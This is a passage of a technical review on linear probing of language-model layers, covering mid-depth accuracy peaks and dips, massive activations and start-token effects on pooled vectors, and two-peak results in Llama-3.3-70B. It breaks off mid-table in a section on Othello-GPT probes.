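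They trained linear probes on every layer of five models, using four multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Probe accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth and then declined. They also tested how well each layer predicts the next token by applying the model's own output matrix to it, a method called the logit lens. These predictions kept improving up to the last layer. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

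On the same school science questions, the trained probes did best in the middle layers, while accuracy with the logit lens barely changed until about half depth and then rose. Part of this difference could come from the logit lens itself, which uses weights trained for the last layer and so does badly at layers that encode the answer differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on three models with a version of the lens that learns a separate correction for each layer, and the curves looked much the same. So a mismatch in encoding probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

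They argue that compression helps probes by concentrating the useful features in fewer dimensions, but the evidence for this is thin. The range from 25% to 75% of the network's depth lies inside the compressed phase and is so wide that almost any curve peaking near the middle would fit. The ablation could have tested the idea directly, but they report only its effects on entropy, sinks and token lengths, not on probe accuracy. It shows that massive activations lower the entropy, but not whether lower entropy makes a layer easier to probe.

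### Why this compression need not hurt a probe

A probe can work even on a layer with 1.1 effective directions because of the causal mask, the rule that each token in a next-token model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start token, as in many models, that token's vector at any given layer is identical for every text.

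A probe on the last token never reads this vector. A probe on the average of all $T$ tokens does, but it can absorb the contribution into its offset:

$$W\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} x_i + b \;=\; W\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} x_i \;+\; \left(b + \frac{W x_0}{T}\right).$$

For texts of equal length, the term in brackets is constant, so the first token doesn't affect the best achievable accuracy. If the lengths differ, $x_0/T$ varies with $T$. In the worked example, its norm is 9.9 for a text of 101 tokens and 91 for a text of 11. But its direction stays the same, so a probe with weights perpendicular to $x_0$ is unaffected by it. Such a probe can still use all but one of several thousand directions.

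Open models differ in whether they use a start token, and training with or without one makes little difference to benchmark scores, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026). Without one, the first token is an ordinary word that varies from text to text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. The massive activation appears at layer 7, and from there on the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction for very different inputs, so it still contributes something close to a constant. A probe for the first word itself would be an exception, because that word probably gets harder to read.

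### When scaling or a weight penalty gets in the way

The argument above is about the best possible probe. In practice, some common steps let the first token interfere.

One of them is scaling each averaged vector to unit length. In the earlier example of 101 tokens, with the ordinary tokens perpendicular to one another, the first token adds a constant of length 9.9 to the average, and the other 100 together add a vector of length 0.99. After scaling, the part that differs between texts has a length of only 0.1, whereas it would have a length of 1 if we had left out the first token. Two unrelated texts would also have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which makes similarity scores look meaningless even where they still rank texts correctly.

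As with the shrunken differences within image classes, a probe can make up for this with larger weights unless a penalty discourages them. Consider a linear regression that predicts $y$, which has variance 1, from a single feature $x = ky$, with a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ on its weight. The fitted prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + \lambda}\, y.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the regression recovers 99% of $y$ at $k = 1$ but only 50% at $k = 0.1$. This shrinkage wouldn't change a yes-or-no classification from one feature, because half of a positive number is still positive. It matters when the probe combines several features, because the penalty shrinks the weak ones most. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each coordinate before training mostly fixes this.

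Too little training can have the same effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used no penalty, but trained each probe for only one pass over the data, with the same learning rate at every layer. They found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow around 40% to 60% of the way through the network. The same short training may therefore get closer to the best probe at some layers than at others, which could shift the peak of the curve.

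### Probes that leave out the start token

If the middle layers did well only because of something in the first token's vector, their advantage should disappear when the probe doesn't receive that vector. The language-model half of the November 2026 study by Odonnat and colleagues comes close to testing this. They probed nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, and removed start tokens and other special tokens before averaging. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models. The normalised stream is the copy of the residual stream that enters the feedforward network.

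| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised stream, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

Across the nine models, probing the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Probing the normalised stream at 60% depth gave 2.0 to 3.5 points more accuracy than probing the last layer's residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues picked 60% after seeing the results, so these gains are slightly overstated, but the best depth for the normalised stream was between 50% and 70% in every family.

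Normalisation gives every token's vector a similar length, so a few long vectors no longer dominate the average. Qwen3 has no start token to remove, so the first word stays in the average with its massive activation, and its vector is probably one of the long ones. Normalisation also helps in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, where the average leaves out the start token, so other tokens' vectors presumably differ in length too, or carry smaller outliers of their own.

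The middle layers therefore keep an advantage without the start token, though it is small for the plain residual stream. The massive activation could still help indirectly, because attention sinks limit how much the other tokens mix. One could test this by probing every layer of models trained to avoid massive activations, like those of Sun and colleagues. If accuracy still peaked in the middle, the compression could not be the reason.

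### A DNA model probed just before the compression

The same pattern has also influenced the choice of layer in a model trained on DNA. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) uses vectors from Evo, a 32-layer model, to predict from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic will work on it. To choose a layer, Tai ran stretches from 50 bacterial genomes through Evo and measured how the activations were distributed at each depth.

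The effective number of directions, which Tai calculated from the singular values instead of their squares, rose to about 1,600 at layers 9 and 10, then fell sharply at layer 11. At layer 11, the largest activations also jumped, and a few tokens, most often the first, came to dominate. Random DNA and repeats of a single letter produced the same jump, so it comes from the model and not from anything biological in the sequence.

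Tai chose layer 10, the last one before the change, partly for numerical reasons. Evo stores its activations in bfloat16, a format with only seven bits for the digits after the leading one. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart, but between 512 and 1,024 they are 4 apart, so rounding erases small differences in very large coordinates. A probe can't recover this lost information the way it can absorb a constant, although the loss affects only the coordinates and tokens with large values.

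Tai cites the account by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues in support of this choice, but places the best layer just before compression begins, whereas they expect probes to do best during it. Layer 10 of 32 is at about 31% of depth, inside their range of 25% to 75%, so it fits both views. Deciding between the two would require measuring probe accuracy on both sides of layer 11. Tai used layer 10 for all the later predictions, on 3,388 genomes, and didn't publish a curve of accuracy by depth. Layer 10 is still a sensible choice, but nobody has compared it with neighbouring layers on the actual task.

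## Language models whose middle layers lose both wording and meaning

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that scores fall to a low point at roughly 40% to 60% of depth and recover in later layers. This pattern appeared both for identifying the words of a text and for several tasks that depend on its meaning. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, by contrast, found the strongest layers in this part of the network.

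### Identifying each token

Rizwan and colleagues tested two next-token models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, in their original and instruction-tuned versions. They also tested two embedding models, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Qwen3-Embedding-8B keeps the causal mask. KaLM starts from Gemma 3 12B but uses full attention, so each token can attend to the whole text.

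A standard linear probe for token identity would need a separate row of weights for each of the 100,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues used a smaller probe that relies on the model's own input embeddings:

1. It transforms the token's vector at the chosen layer, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a square matrix.
2. It scales $z$ and every input embedding $e_v$ to unit length. The score for token $v$ is their dot product.
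3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct token more probable.

$W$ starts as the identity matrix, with a very weak penalty for moving far from it. The training text was typically up to 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each.

Probes can easily identify the token from the earliest layers. Their accuracy then falls to a low across roughly the middle half of the network, partly recovers, and falls again near the output. Voita and colleagues found no recovery in their small next-token model, where information about the current token kept falling. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, and also report that information about word identity is strong early and weakens with depth. The recovery may therefore be specific to certain models, or to this type of probe.

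Part of the early fall in accuracy could come from the model joining pieces of words. When a tokenizer splits "table" into "ta" and "ble", the model has to combine the pieces, and it builds the vector for the whole word at the last piece. That vector may then identify "table" better than it identifies "ble". In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) looked for where this happens by copying the output of single components from one run of a model into another. In all twelve models they tested, most of the joining took place in the first 6% to 30% of layers. That is too early to explain a low in the middle layers by itself, and the joining doesn't explain why accuracy would recover.

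### The word was still in its own vector

In wav2vec 2.0, attention could have moved phone information to neighbouring frames during the dip and brought it back later. The causal mask rules this out for token identity in Llama and Gemma. Vectors at earlier positions depend only on earlier tokens, and vectors at later positions cannot send anything back. If $x_t$ is the current token and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, then

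$$I(x_t;\, h_t^{\text{middle}} \mid x_{<t}) \;\ge\; I(x_t;\, h_t^{\text{late}} \mid x_{<t}).$$

If a late probe recovers information about a token that couldn't be guessed from the preceding text, that information must have been in the token's own vector throughout the dip. So the middle layers of these models haven't deleted it. Either they store it in a form that is harder for the probe to recover, or something else in the vector interferes. This argument doesn't apply to KaLM, where information can move in both directions.

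The probe may cause part of the drop in accuracy. A standard probe learns a separate direction for each token, but this one uses a single matrix for all tokens. If a layer swapped only the vectors for "cat" and "Paris", a standard probe would learn the new directions. This probe would probably confuse the two words, because no single matrix can swap their vectors and leave 100,000 others in place.

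Training could also favour some layers over others. Scaling $z$ to unit length makes the problem non-convex, so a low score could be due to poor optimisation. Starting from the identity matrix suits early layers, whose vectors still resemble the input embeddings. There are also at most about 150,000 training tokens to fit a matrix that has more than nine million entries even in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Sentence-level scores

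To measure meaning, Rizwan and colleagues tested every layer on selected tasks from MTEB, the text embedding benchmark that Skean and colleagues also used. They averaged the token vectors for the original and instruction-tuned models and used the last token's vector for the embedding models.

| Type of task | How the benchmark scores a layer | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Trains a linear probe | Dip |
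| Pair classification (is this a duplicate question?) | Compares vectors directly | Dip |
| Similarity of two sentences | Compares vectors directly | Dip |
| Retrieval | Ranks documents by similarity | Dip |
| Reranking | Ranks a short list by similarity | Nearly flat |
| Clustering | Groups vectors with k-means | Rises unevenly |

Retrieval scores dip and reranking scores don't, which is odd because both tasks rank texts by the similarity of their vectors. Perhaps reranking's short list of candidates leaves less room for the score to change.

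Rizwan and colleagues show these curves only as plots, without a table of scores, and they used large test sets instead of repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how deep the dips are. They write that performance degrades in the middle layers, but in their conclusion they call it nearly constant there. The embedding models' scores level off or rise slowly through the middle layers, with no clear fall, and then rise sharply. For all the models, the best scores usually come from the last few layers, though not always from the very last.

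In a further test that did not average tokens, Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to predict which sense of a word a text uses, from among the 1,000 most frequent senses in the training data. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the later ones, which did no better than the early layers.

Sense accuracy partly reflects how well a probe can identify the word, because many words have one dominant sense and a probe that identifies the word will usually guess the sense correctly. If word identity becomes harder to read, sense accuracy should fall even if the layer distinguishes the senses of each word as well as before. Giving every probe the word's original embedding, as Hewitt and colleagues did for parts of speech, would separate the loss of word identity from the loss of meaning.

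The classification tasks have a milder version of the same problem. One task is to sort bank customers' questions by topic, which a few keywords often reveal. The simultaneous losses of wording and meaning could therefore partly be the same loss, measured by two tests.

### Paraphrases against lookalikes

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a layer places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor, which has similar wording but a different meaning. In one example, the original sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building. The paraphrase describes a building that contains a parked motorcycle, and the distractor changes "inside" in the original to "outside".

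They scaled the sentence vectors to unit length and measured the distances between the original $a$, the paraphrase $p$ and the distractor $d$. A layer succeeds if

$$\text{dist}(a, p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a, d),\ \text{dist}(p, d)\}.$$

The test used 4,752 triplets of image captions from the SugarCrepe++ dataset and 125,000 triplets of factual statements from CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. Random distances would succeed a third of the time.

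With averaged tokens, success often dipped briefly in the middle layers, then recovered and stabilised, while with the last token it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same range. Averaging did better overall on CounterFact, but the difference was smaller on the captions. Instruction tuning made little difference until about halfway through the network, after which the tuned models improved faster. When Rizwan and colleagues tried four prompt formats on the tuned Gemma model, the curves for averaged tokens barely changed, but those for the last token varied more in the second half of the network.

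The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but still struggled with captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation. Wording also influences layers well beyond the middle. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares token vectors from layer 40 of DeBERTa-XLarge. For each of 500 articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was unrelated to its content. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which relies on the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

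Editing 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B had a similar effect, changing the model's top prediction for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording.

Shared wording causes the most errors on the paraphrase test in the middle layers, where the token probe is also least accurate at identifying words. Recoding would explain both results. If a layer gives each word a new vector that the probe can't decode, two sentences with seven words in common still share seven vectors that are nearly identical apart from the effects of context. The sentences' average vectors therefore stay close together.

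### How a start token could favour the distractor

The dip in the paraphrase test could also come partly from averaging. Llama and Gemma put a start token before every text, and in many models this token carries a massive activation through the middle layers. The formula that Rizwan and colleagues give for the average includes every token. If the start token is among them, the average is $(x_0 + S)/T$, where $x_0$ is the start token's vector, $S$ is the sum of the other vectors, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Scaling to unit length cancels $T$ and leaves

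$$\frac{x_0 + S}{\|x_0 + S\|} \;\approx\; \frac{x_0}{\|x_0\|} + \frac{S}{\|x_0\|}$$

when $x_0$ is much longer than $S$ and perpendicular to it. The first term is the same for every text, so the distance between two texts depends on the difference between their sums. A longer text has a larger sum. Without $x_0$, scaling would give $S/\|S\|$, and only the direction of the sum would matter.

This penalises paraphrases because they often have a different number of words from the original, whereas a distractor that changes one word has the same number. The original motorcycle sentence and its distractor have eight words each, and the paraphrase has six. Suppose each word adds 1 to the first coordinate of $S$, and the second coordinate reflects meaning. Let $S$ be $(8, 4)$ for the original, $(6, 3)$ for the paraphrase and $(8, 3)$ for the distractor, and let $x_0$ have length 1,000.

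| Distance between | Without the start token | With the start token |
|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Original and distractor | 0.105 | 0.0010 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 0.105 | 0.0020 |

The layer passes the test without the start token and fails with it, although the vectors of the actual words are the same.

This explanation fits the finding that, in both the benchmark and the paraphrase test, sentence-level scores fall with averaged vectors but plateau or rise slowly with last-token vectors. The timing fits only roughly, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that compression begins at around 20% of depth in many models, well before the dip. The start token also can't explain the dips in token identity and word sense, because Rizwan and colleagues probed single tokens for those. Repeating the test with the start token left out of the averages would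 show how much it contributes.

### Strong middle layers or weak ones

The disagreement involves more than two studies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test by Skean and colleagues on larger next-token models and found that layers between 25% and 75% of depth outperformed early and late layers by 10% to 20%.

| | Skean and colleagues | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
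|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | Larger next-token models | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models |
| Benchmark tasks | 32, none of them retrieval | The same 32 | 15 plus clustering, with retrieval |
| Best layers | Often around half depth | 25% to 75% of depth | Usually the last few |

Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of "the middle". If accuracy peaks at 35% of depth, dips at 50% and peaks again at 70%, the best layers are between 25% and 75% of depth, but the layers around the midpoint are weak. Different definitions can't explain the whole conflict, because the last few layers of a network lie outside that range.

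The choice of tasks explains less than one might expect. Of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used, ten involve clustering or reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues found no dip, and the other 22 are of types where scores do dip. If scores on those 22 fell by 3 points and the rest stayed level, the average would fall by about 2 points. Scores on the other ten would have to rise by 6.6 points at the same depth to cancel this drop. The 32 tasks also include all three classification datasets that Rizwan and colleagues used.

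The remaining possible explanations are the models and the pooling. Skean and colleagues don't specify in their test setup how they pooled tokens for the benchmark, so their pooling may have differed. The study of nine language models by Odonnat and colleagues also covered Gemma 3 12B and averaged the tokens, but removed the start token first. On its classification tasks, the residual stream scored 1.1 points higher at 60% depth than at the last layer. This makes a deep dip at 60% unlikely for that kind of task, though accuracy could still be lower at 50%. Running Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the same tasks, with and without the start token, would separate the effects of model and pooling.

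### Why low entropy is not enough

Rizwan and colleagues also measured matrix-based entropy across the tokens of each text. Entropy fell towards the middle layers and then rose, and their scores dipped where it was lowest and beginning to rise. Skean and colleagues had associated the same low-entropy region with the best layers. However, Skean and colleagues' theory is closer to Rizwan and colleagues' result, since it implies that compressing a text's tokens too much makes different texts harder to tell apart.

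Rizwan and colleagues report that KaLM has a similar valley in its scores although its entropy stays roughly constant with depth. A fall in entropy therefore can't be necessary for the dip, though it could still contribute in other models. This evidence is slight because they mention the result only briefly, it comes from one model, and the sentence-level scores of their embedding models levelled off in the middle instead of falling. But there was already good reason to doubt that entropy matters much here, because a single token often accounts for most of the compression.

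### Surface form suppressed before meaning is organised

Rizwan and colleagues interpret the dip as a transition in which the model suppresses surface form in the middle layers before it has fully organised the meaning, so neither is easy to read there. They acknowledge that probing alone doesn't establish a mechanism.

The rise in sentence-level scores in later layers fits the idea that the model suppresses wording to make room for meaning, but the recovery of token identity fits it less well. On that account, wording should stay hard to decode as meaning becomes easier to decode. Instead, probe accuracy recovers for both over much of the same range of layers. This suggests a cause that affects both, such as a temporary change in how the model encodes them, interference from other features, or differences in scale that make probes harder to train.

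The most useful test would be a nonlinear probe for token identity at the same layers, which Rizwan and colleagues leave to future work. If a small neural network trained on the same vectors identified tokens as well at 50% of depth as at 10%, the dip would only show that token identity becomes harder to decode linearly, and "suppressed" would be the wrong word for what happens to the surface form. If the nonlinear probe's accuracy dipped just as much, interference or too little training data would become more likely explanations. Even then, deletion would be ruled out in Llama and Gemma for any information that the later layers recover.

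## Two accuracy peaks in an 80-layer Llama model

Rizwan and colleagues found their dip around the middle of models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a dip earlier in the network. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed the model's 80 layers. Probes for relations between words were most accurate at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33, with a dip in between. The 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B had only one peak.

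### Relations between words in very short texts

Bogdan fed the models short texts and probed the residual stream entering each layer and the outputs of the layer's attention and feedforward network. Most of the probes were support vector machines, classifiers that place the dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest examples. To predict the ratings of objects in scenes, Bogdan used linear regression with a weight penalty.

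| Property | Example text | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Features of one object, such as being edible | "An apple" | 300 objects, 20 features |
| How likely an object is to be in a scene | "In a farm, a tractor" | 342 pairs |
| Whether two things are related | "A church and organ" | 60 pairs, in both orders |
| Whether an animal would eat a food | "A leaf and a deer" | Herbivores and carnivores, plants and meat |
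| Whether an analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 50 analogies, each in four orders |

The analogy test has a hard version, in which the invalid texts swap the last two words ("a chicken and an egg"). Let $a$ be $+1$ if the first pair runs from young to adult and $-1$ if it runs the other way, and let $b$ be the same for the second pair. The analogy is valid when $ab = 1$. Each word is equally common at each position in valid and invalid texts, so a linear probe can't succeed by adding up evidence from separate words. As in the two-bit example, the probe needs a layer where the model has computed something like the product $ab$.

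The animal test has the same structure, because a leaf is the right food for a deer but not for a lion. Bogdan trained these probes on herbivores and tested them on carnivores, then did the reverse.

### One peak in the small model, two in the large one

In the 3-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy peaked at layers 2 to 7 for object features, layers 8 to 12 for two-word relations, and layers 10 to 15 for analogies. This order fits the common view that later layers represent more abstract properties.

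The 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate on the animal test and the hard analogies, but not on scenes and general relatedness. All four tests produced the double peak. The dip between the peaks was sharpest in the attention outputs, also clear in the feedforward outputs, and less distinct in the residual stream. Bogdan doesn't give figures for its depth at any of the three locations.

Layers 17 to 24 may add little information about the relation, like the bypassed layers of ResNet34, while the residual stream still carries it. If so, probing only the residual stream would show a shallower dip.

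The two models look more alike when their layers are compared by relative depth. The large model's second peak lies at 31% to 41% of its depth, and the small model's peak for two-word relations lies at 29% to 43%. The large model is therefore unusual in having an earlier peak, at 15% to 20%. In the small model, a dip with the same relative width as the one between the large model's peaks would cover fewer than three layers and be easy to miss.

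### Reading a relation after 100 words of filler

Bogdan also put about 100 words of filler after the target text and probed the last word of the filler. The filler was almost identical in every text and always ended in "explore", a word unrelated to churches or organs, so any information about them must have reached it through attention. In the small model, accuracy stayed well above chance but peaked in deeper layers than it did without the filler. Putting the filler before the target text instead made almost no difference, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain the shift.

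In the large model, accuracy for the buried relations rose through the layers where accuracy for the short texts dipped. It peaked around layer 33, where accuracy for the short texts reached its second peak.

Because of the causal mask, the filler can't change the vector at "organ", so the two curves show two positions in the same run of the model. While the relation becomes harder to decode from what the layers add at "organ", information about it is reaching later words. This is evidence against the idea that the heads in these layers are just attending to an attention sink and contributing little.

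The match in timing is suggestive, but two curves with only a few turns can line up by chance. Bogdan also rescaled each curve to the same mean and spread before comparing them, which hides how large the changes are.

### Two hierarchies or one updated representation

Bogdan offers two explanations and describes both as speculation. The first is that the model contains two overlapping hierarchies. One works from grammar up to the meaning of a phrase or sentence, and its results feed the other, which takes in the wider context. The second explanation is that the model forms a local representation at the first peak, draws on the wider context during the dip, and then updates the representation.

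One difficulty for the updating explanation is that "A church and organ" gives the model almost no wider context to use. The model may go through the same steps whatever the text, but in that case the short texts can't show what the updating achieves.

A simpler possibility is that the model works out the relation again from the two words, which it couldn't do with a word's identity. The second peak therefore doesn't show that the model kept the relation it had computed at the first peak.

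Interventions on a model of the same size make it plausible that there are two separate computations. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) showed Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens and had it complete a third. They copied attention and feedforward outputs between prompts in which the same token played different roles in the pattern.

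In early layers, the effect of copying the outputs on the model's answer was concentrated at the last item of each example, where the model computes how the items relate. In intermediate layers, it was concentrated at the end of the prompt, where the model uses the pattern to predict the next token.

In a text as short as "A church and organ", the last item is also the end of the prompt, so a probe there could detect both stages. A probe at "explore" would detect only the later stage, which fits the buried-text result. The analogy is loose because the random-token task involves no word meanings, and Yang and colleagues measured effects on the model's answer rather than probe accuracy.

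### The zigzag in attention outputs

From about layer 40 to layer 70 of the large model, accuracy on the attention outputs jumps up and down from one layer to the next. Bogdan correlated the change in accuracy at each layer with the change at the next. The correlation averaged −0.33 over seven experiments, so a fall tended to follow a rise. Changes two, three or four layers apart were almost uncorrelated.

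The changes also tended to occur at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31 over the second half of the network. Bogdan concludes that adjacent attention layers coordinate what they represent.

The negative correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because random noise produces it too. Suppose accuracy at layer $k$ is a constant plus an independent error $e_k$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Two successive changes are $e_k - e_{k-1}$ and $e_{k+1} - e_k$. They share $e_k$ with opposite signs, so their correlation is

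$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

Changes further apart share no error, so their correlation is zero. If accuracy truly alternated between high and low, changes two layers apart would have a strong positive correlation.

| | Adjacent changes | Changes two layers apart | Agreement between experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, attention outputs | −0.33 | Near 0 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, attention outputs | −0.41 | Not reported | 0.06 |
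| Independent noise | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, unrelated differences between layers | −0.5 | 0 | Positive |
| Strict alternation | −1 | +1 | Positive |

The small model's zigzag looks like noise, but the large model's agreement between experiments does not, so some of the large model's attention layers probably add more information about relations than others. The fourth row of the table is enough to explain this without any coordination between neighbouring layers. Three of the seven experiments also probed the same final word after the same filler, which could raise the agreement. The feedforward outputs from layer 40 onwards had a similar correlation between adjacent changes (−0.34), but their swings were much smaller and agreed less between experiments (0.18).

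### How strong the evidence for the double peak is

The datasets are small. Sixty word pairs in two orders give 120 texts, so at 75% accuracy the standard error would be about four percentage points, or more if the probe tends to get both orders of a pair right or both wrong. Probes at neighbouring layers use the same texts, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes differences between layers somewhat more reliable than this standard error implies.

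The test examples may also overlap with the training examples. For the scene ratings, Bogdan kept all the texts about one object in the same part of the data, but he doesn't describe a similar precaution for the word pairs or analogies. If "A church and organ" was in the training set and "An organ and church" in the test set, a probe could recognise the pair without detecting a relation. Overlap can't explain the whole pattern, because the double peak also appeared in the scene ratings and in the animal test, where the training and test animals had different diets. Agreement across four tests with different words and labels is the best evidence that the dip is real.

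The claim that the double peak emerges with scale is less secure, because the two Llama models differ in depth as well as size. The larger one is also instruction-tuned, since Meta released no other version of Llama 3.3. The same author says the results replicate in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, which makes it less likely that the double peak is a quirk of Llama. They don't replicate in DeepSeek-V2.5-236B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, so a large total number of parameters isn't enough to produce the double peak.

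Studies of smaller models help only a little. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) used 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, including synonyms and antonyms, and kept the training and test words separate. In models up to Llama 3.1 8B, probes did best around the middle layers, but the exact peak was uncertain even with this much data. The relations were easier to read from the residual stream and feedforward outputs than from the attention outputs, where Bogdan found the clearest double peak.

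Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied four-term analogies in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They blocked the last token from attending to earlier words and found that information from the second and third terms mattered most in the middle and upper layers. They don't report two peaks, but they blocked attention in a fifth of the layers at a time, so they could have missed a dip like the one in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which covers a tenth of the layers.

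### A reasoning score that falls below zero in Gemma-2-2B

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) reports another mid-network fall in probe accuracy, in Gemma-2-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters. One of the paper's probes distinguishes questions that require combining several facts, such as one asking for an earlier film by the director of *Spirited Away*, from questions that require recalling a single fact, such as when workers completed the Eiffel Tower.

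At each layer, the probe's direction runs from the average vector of the recall questions, $\mu^-$, to that of the reasoning questions, $\mu^+$. A question with vector $h$ gets the score

$$S = w^\top h, \qquad w = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|}.$$

With the layer 0 value subtracted, the average score of the reasoning questions was below zero at layers 6 to 14 and recovered at layer 15. Palit and colleagues suggest that combining facts takes deeper processing, and that this temporarily pushes the residual stream towards simple recall.

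But a probe can be accurate even when its average score is low. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with $\mu^+ = 2$ and $\mu^- = 5$. Then $w = -1$, and the average scores are −2 for reasoning questions and −5 for recall questions. Both are negative, but a threshold halfway between them, at −3.5, can still separate the two groups. Palit and colleagues also set their threshold at the halfway point. With a corrected version of the direction, their probe was 87.6% accurate on held-out questions at layer 15, even though every prompt in their later intervention tests had a negative score at that layer.

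The direction and scale of the activations also change from layer to layer, so the average score can fall because the activations for both kinds of question have shifted together. It's therefore unclear whether linear decodability dipped along with the score.

### Testing whether one peak depends on the other

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the main open question is whether the second peak depends on the first. An experiment in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) suggests a way to find out. It used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which unlike Llama fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and attends in both directions. The experiment also found two peaks, but it used interventions to measure how much a set of layers contributes to the model's answer, whereas probes measure how well a property can be read from those layers.

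They hid both the subject and the object of a factual statement, so that the model could no longer name the object. Then they restored the subject's original activations at selected layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{hidden}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Guo and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and found one accuracy peak at layers 0 to 8 and another at layers 18 to 25. To test whether these two groups of layers work in series or in parallel, they restored one group while holding the other at its values from the run with the hidden subject.

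| Layers restored | Other peak left free | Other peak held |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0 to 8) | 0.946 | 0.019 |
| Late (18 to 25) | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The early peak has almost no effect if its results can't pass through the late layers, so the two work in series. The second row isn't further evidence of this, because the early layers already have their hidden-subject values when only the late layers are restored. The late peak is also partly a product of the method. When Guo and colleagues tested single layers, no feedforward network had an effect above about 0.03. They concluded that the late peak is a sum of many small contributions rather than a second place where the model looks up the fact.

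A version for the 70-billion-parameter Llama could work as follows:

1. Run the model on a related pair, "A church and organ", and on an unrelated one, "A spoon and organ".
2. In the related run, replace the attention and feedforward outputs at "organ" in layers 12 to 16 with those from the unrelated run.
3. Apply the probes already trained at layers 25 to 33, and see whether they still classify the pair as related.

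Replacing only these outputs is important because replacing the whole residual stream would also remove what earlier layers had written about "church". If the second peak disappeared, that would mean it depends on the relation computed at the first. If it remained, the later layers could work out the relation from the words without that earlier result. Both of Bogdan's explanations predict some dependence, because in both the later stage uses the results of the earlier one.

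## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on the same layers

When a linear probe does badly at some layer, the obvious next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the layer may have kept the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a nonlinear probe can also succeed because the probe itself computes the property, and it can fail because it was trained on too little data.

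### Othello-GPT: black, white or empty

Othello is a two-player board game on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs in a line between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

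They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer. The table gives error rates in percent. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

| Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
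| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
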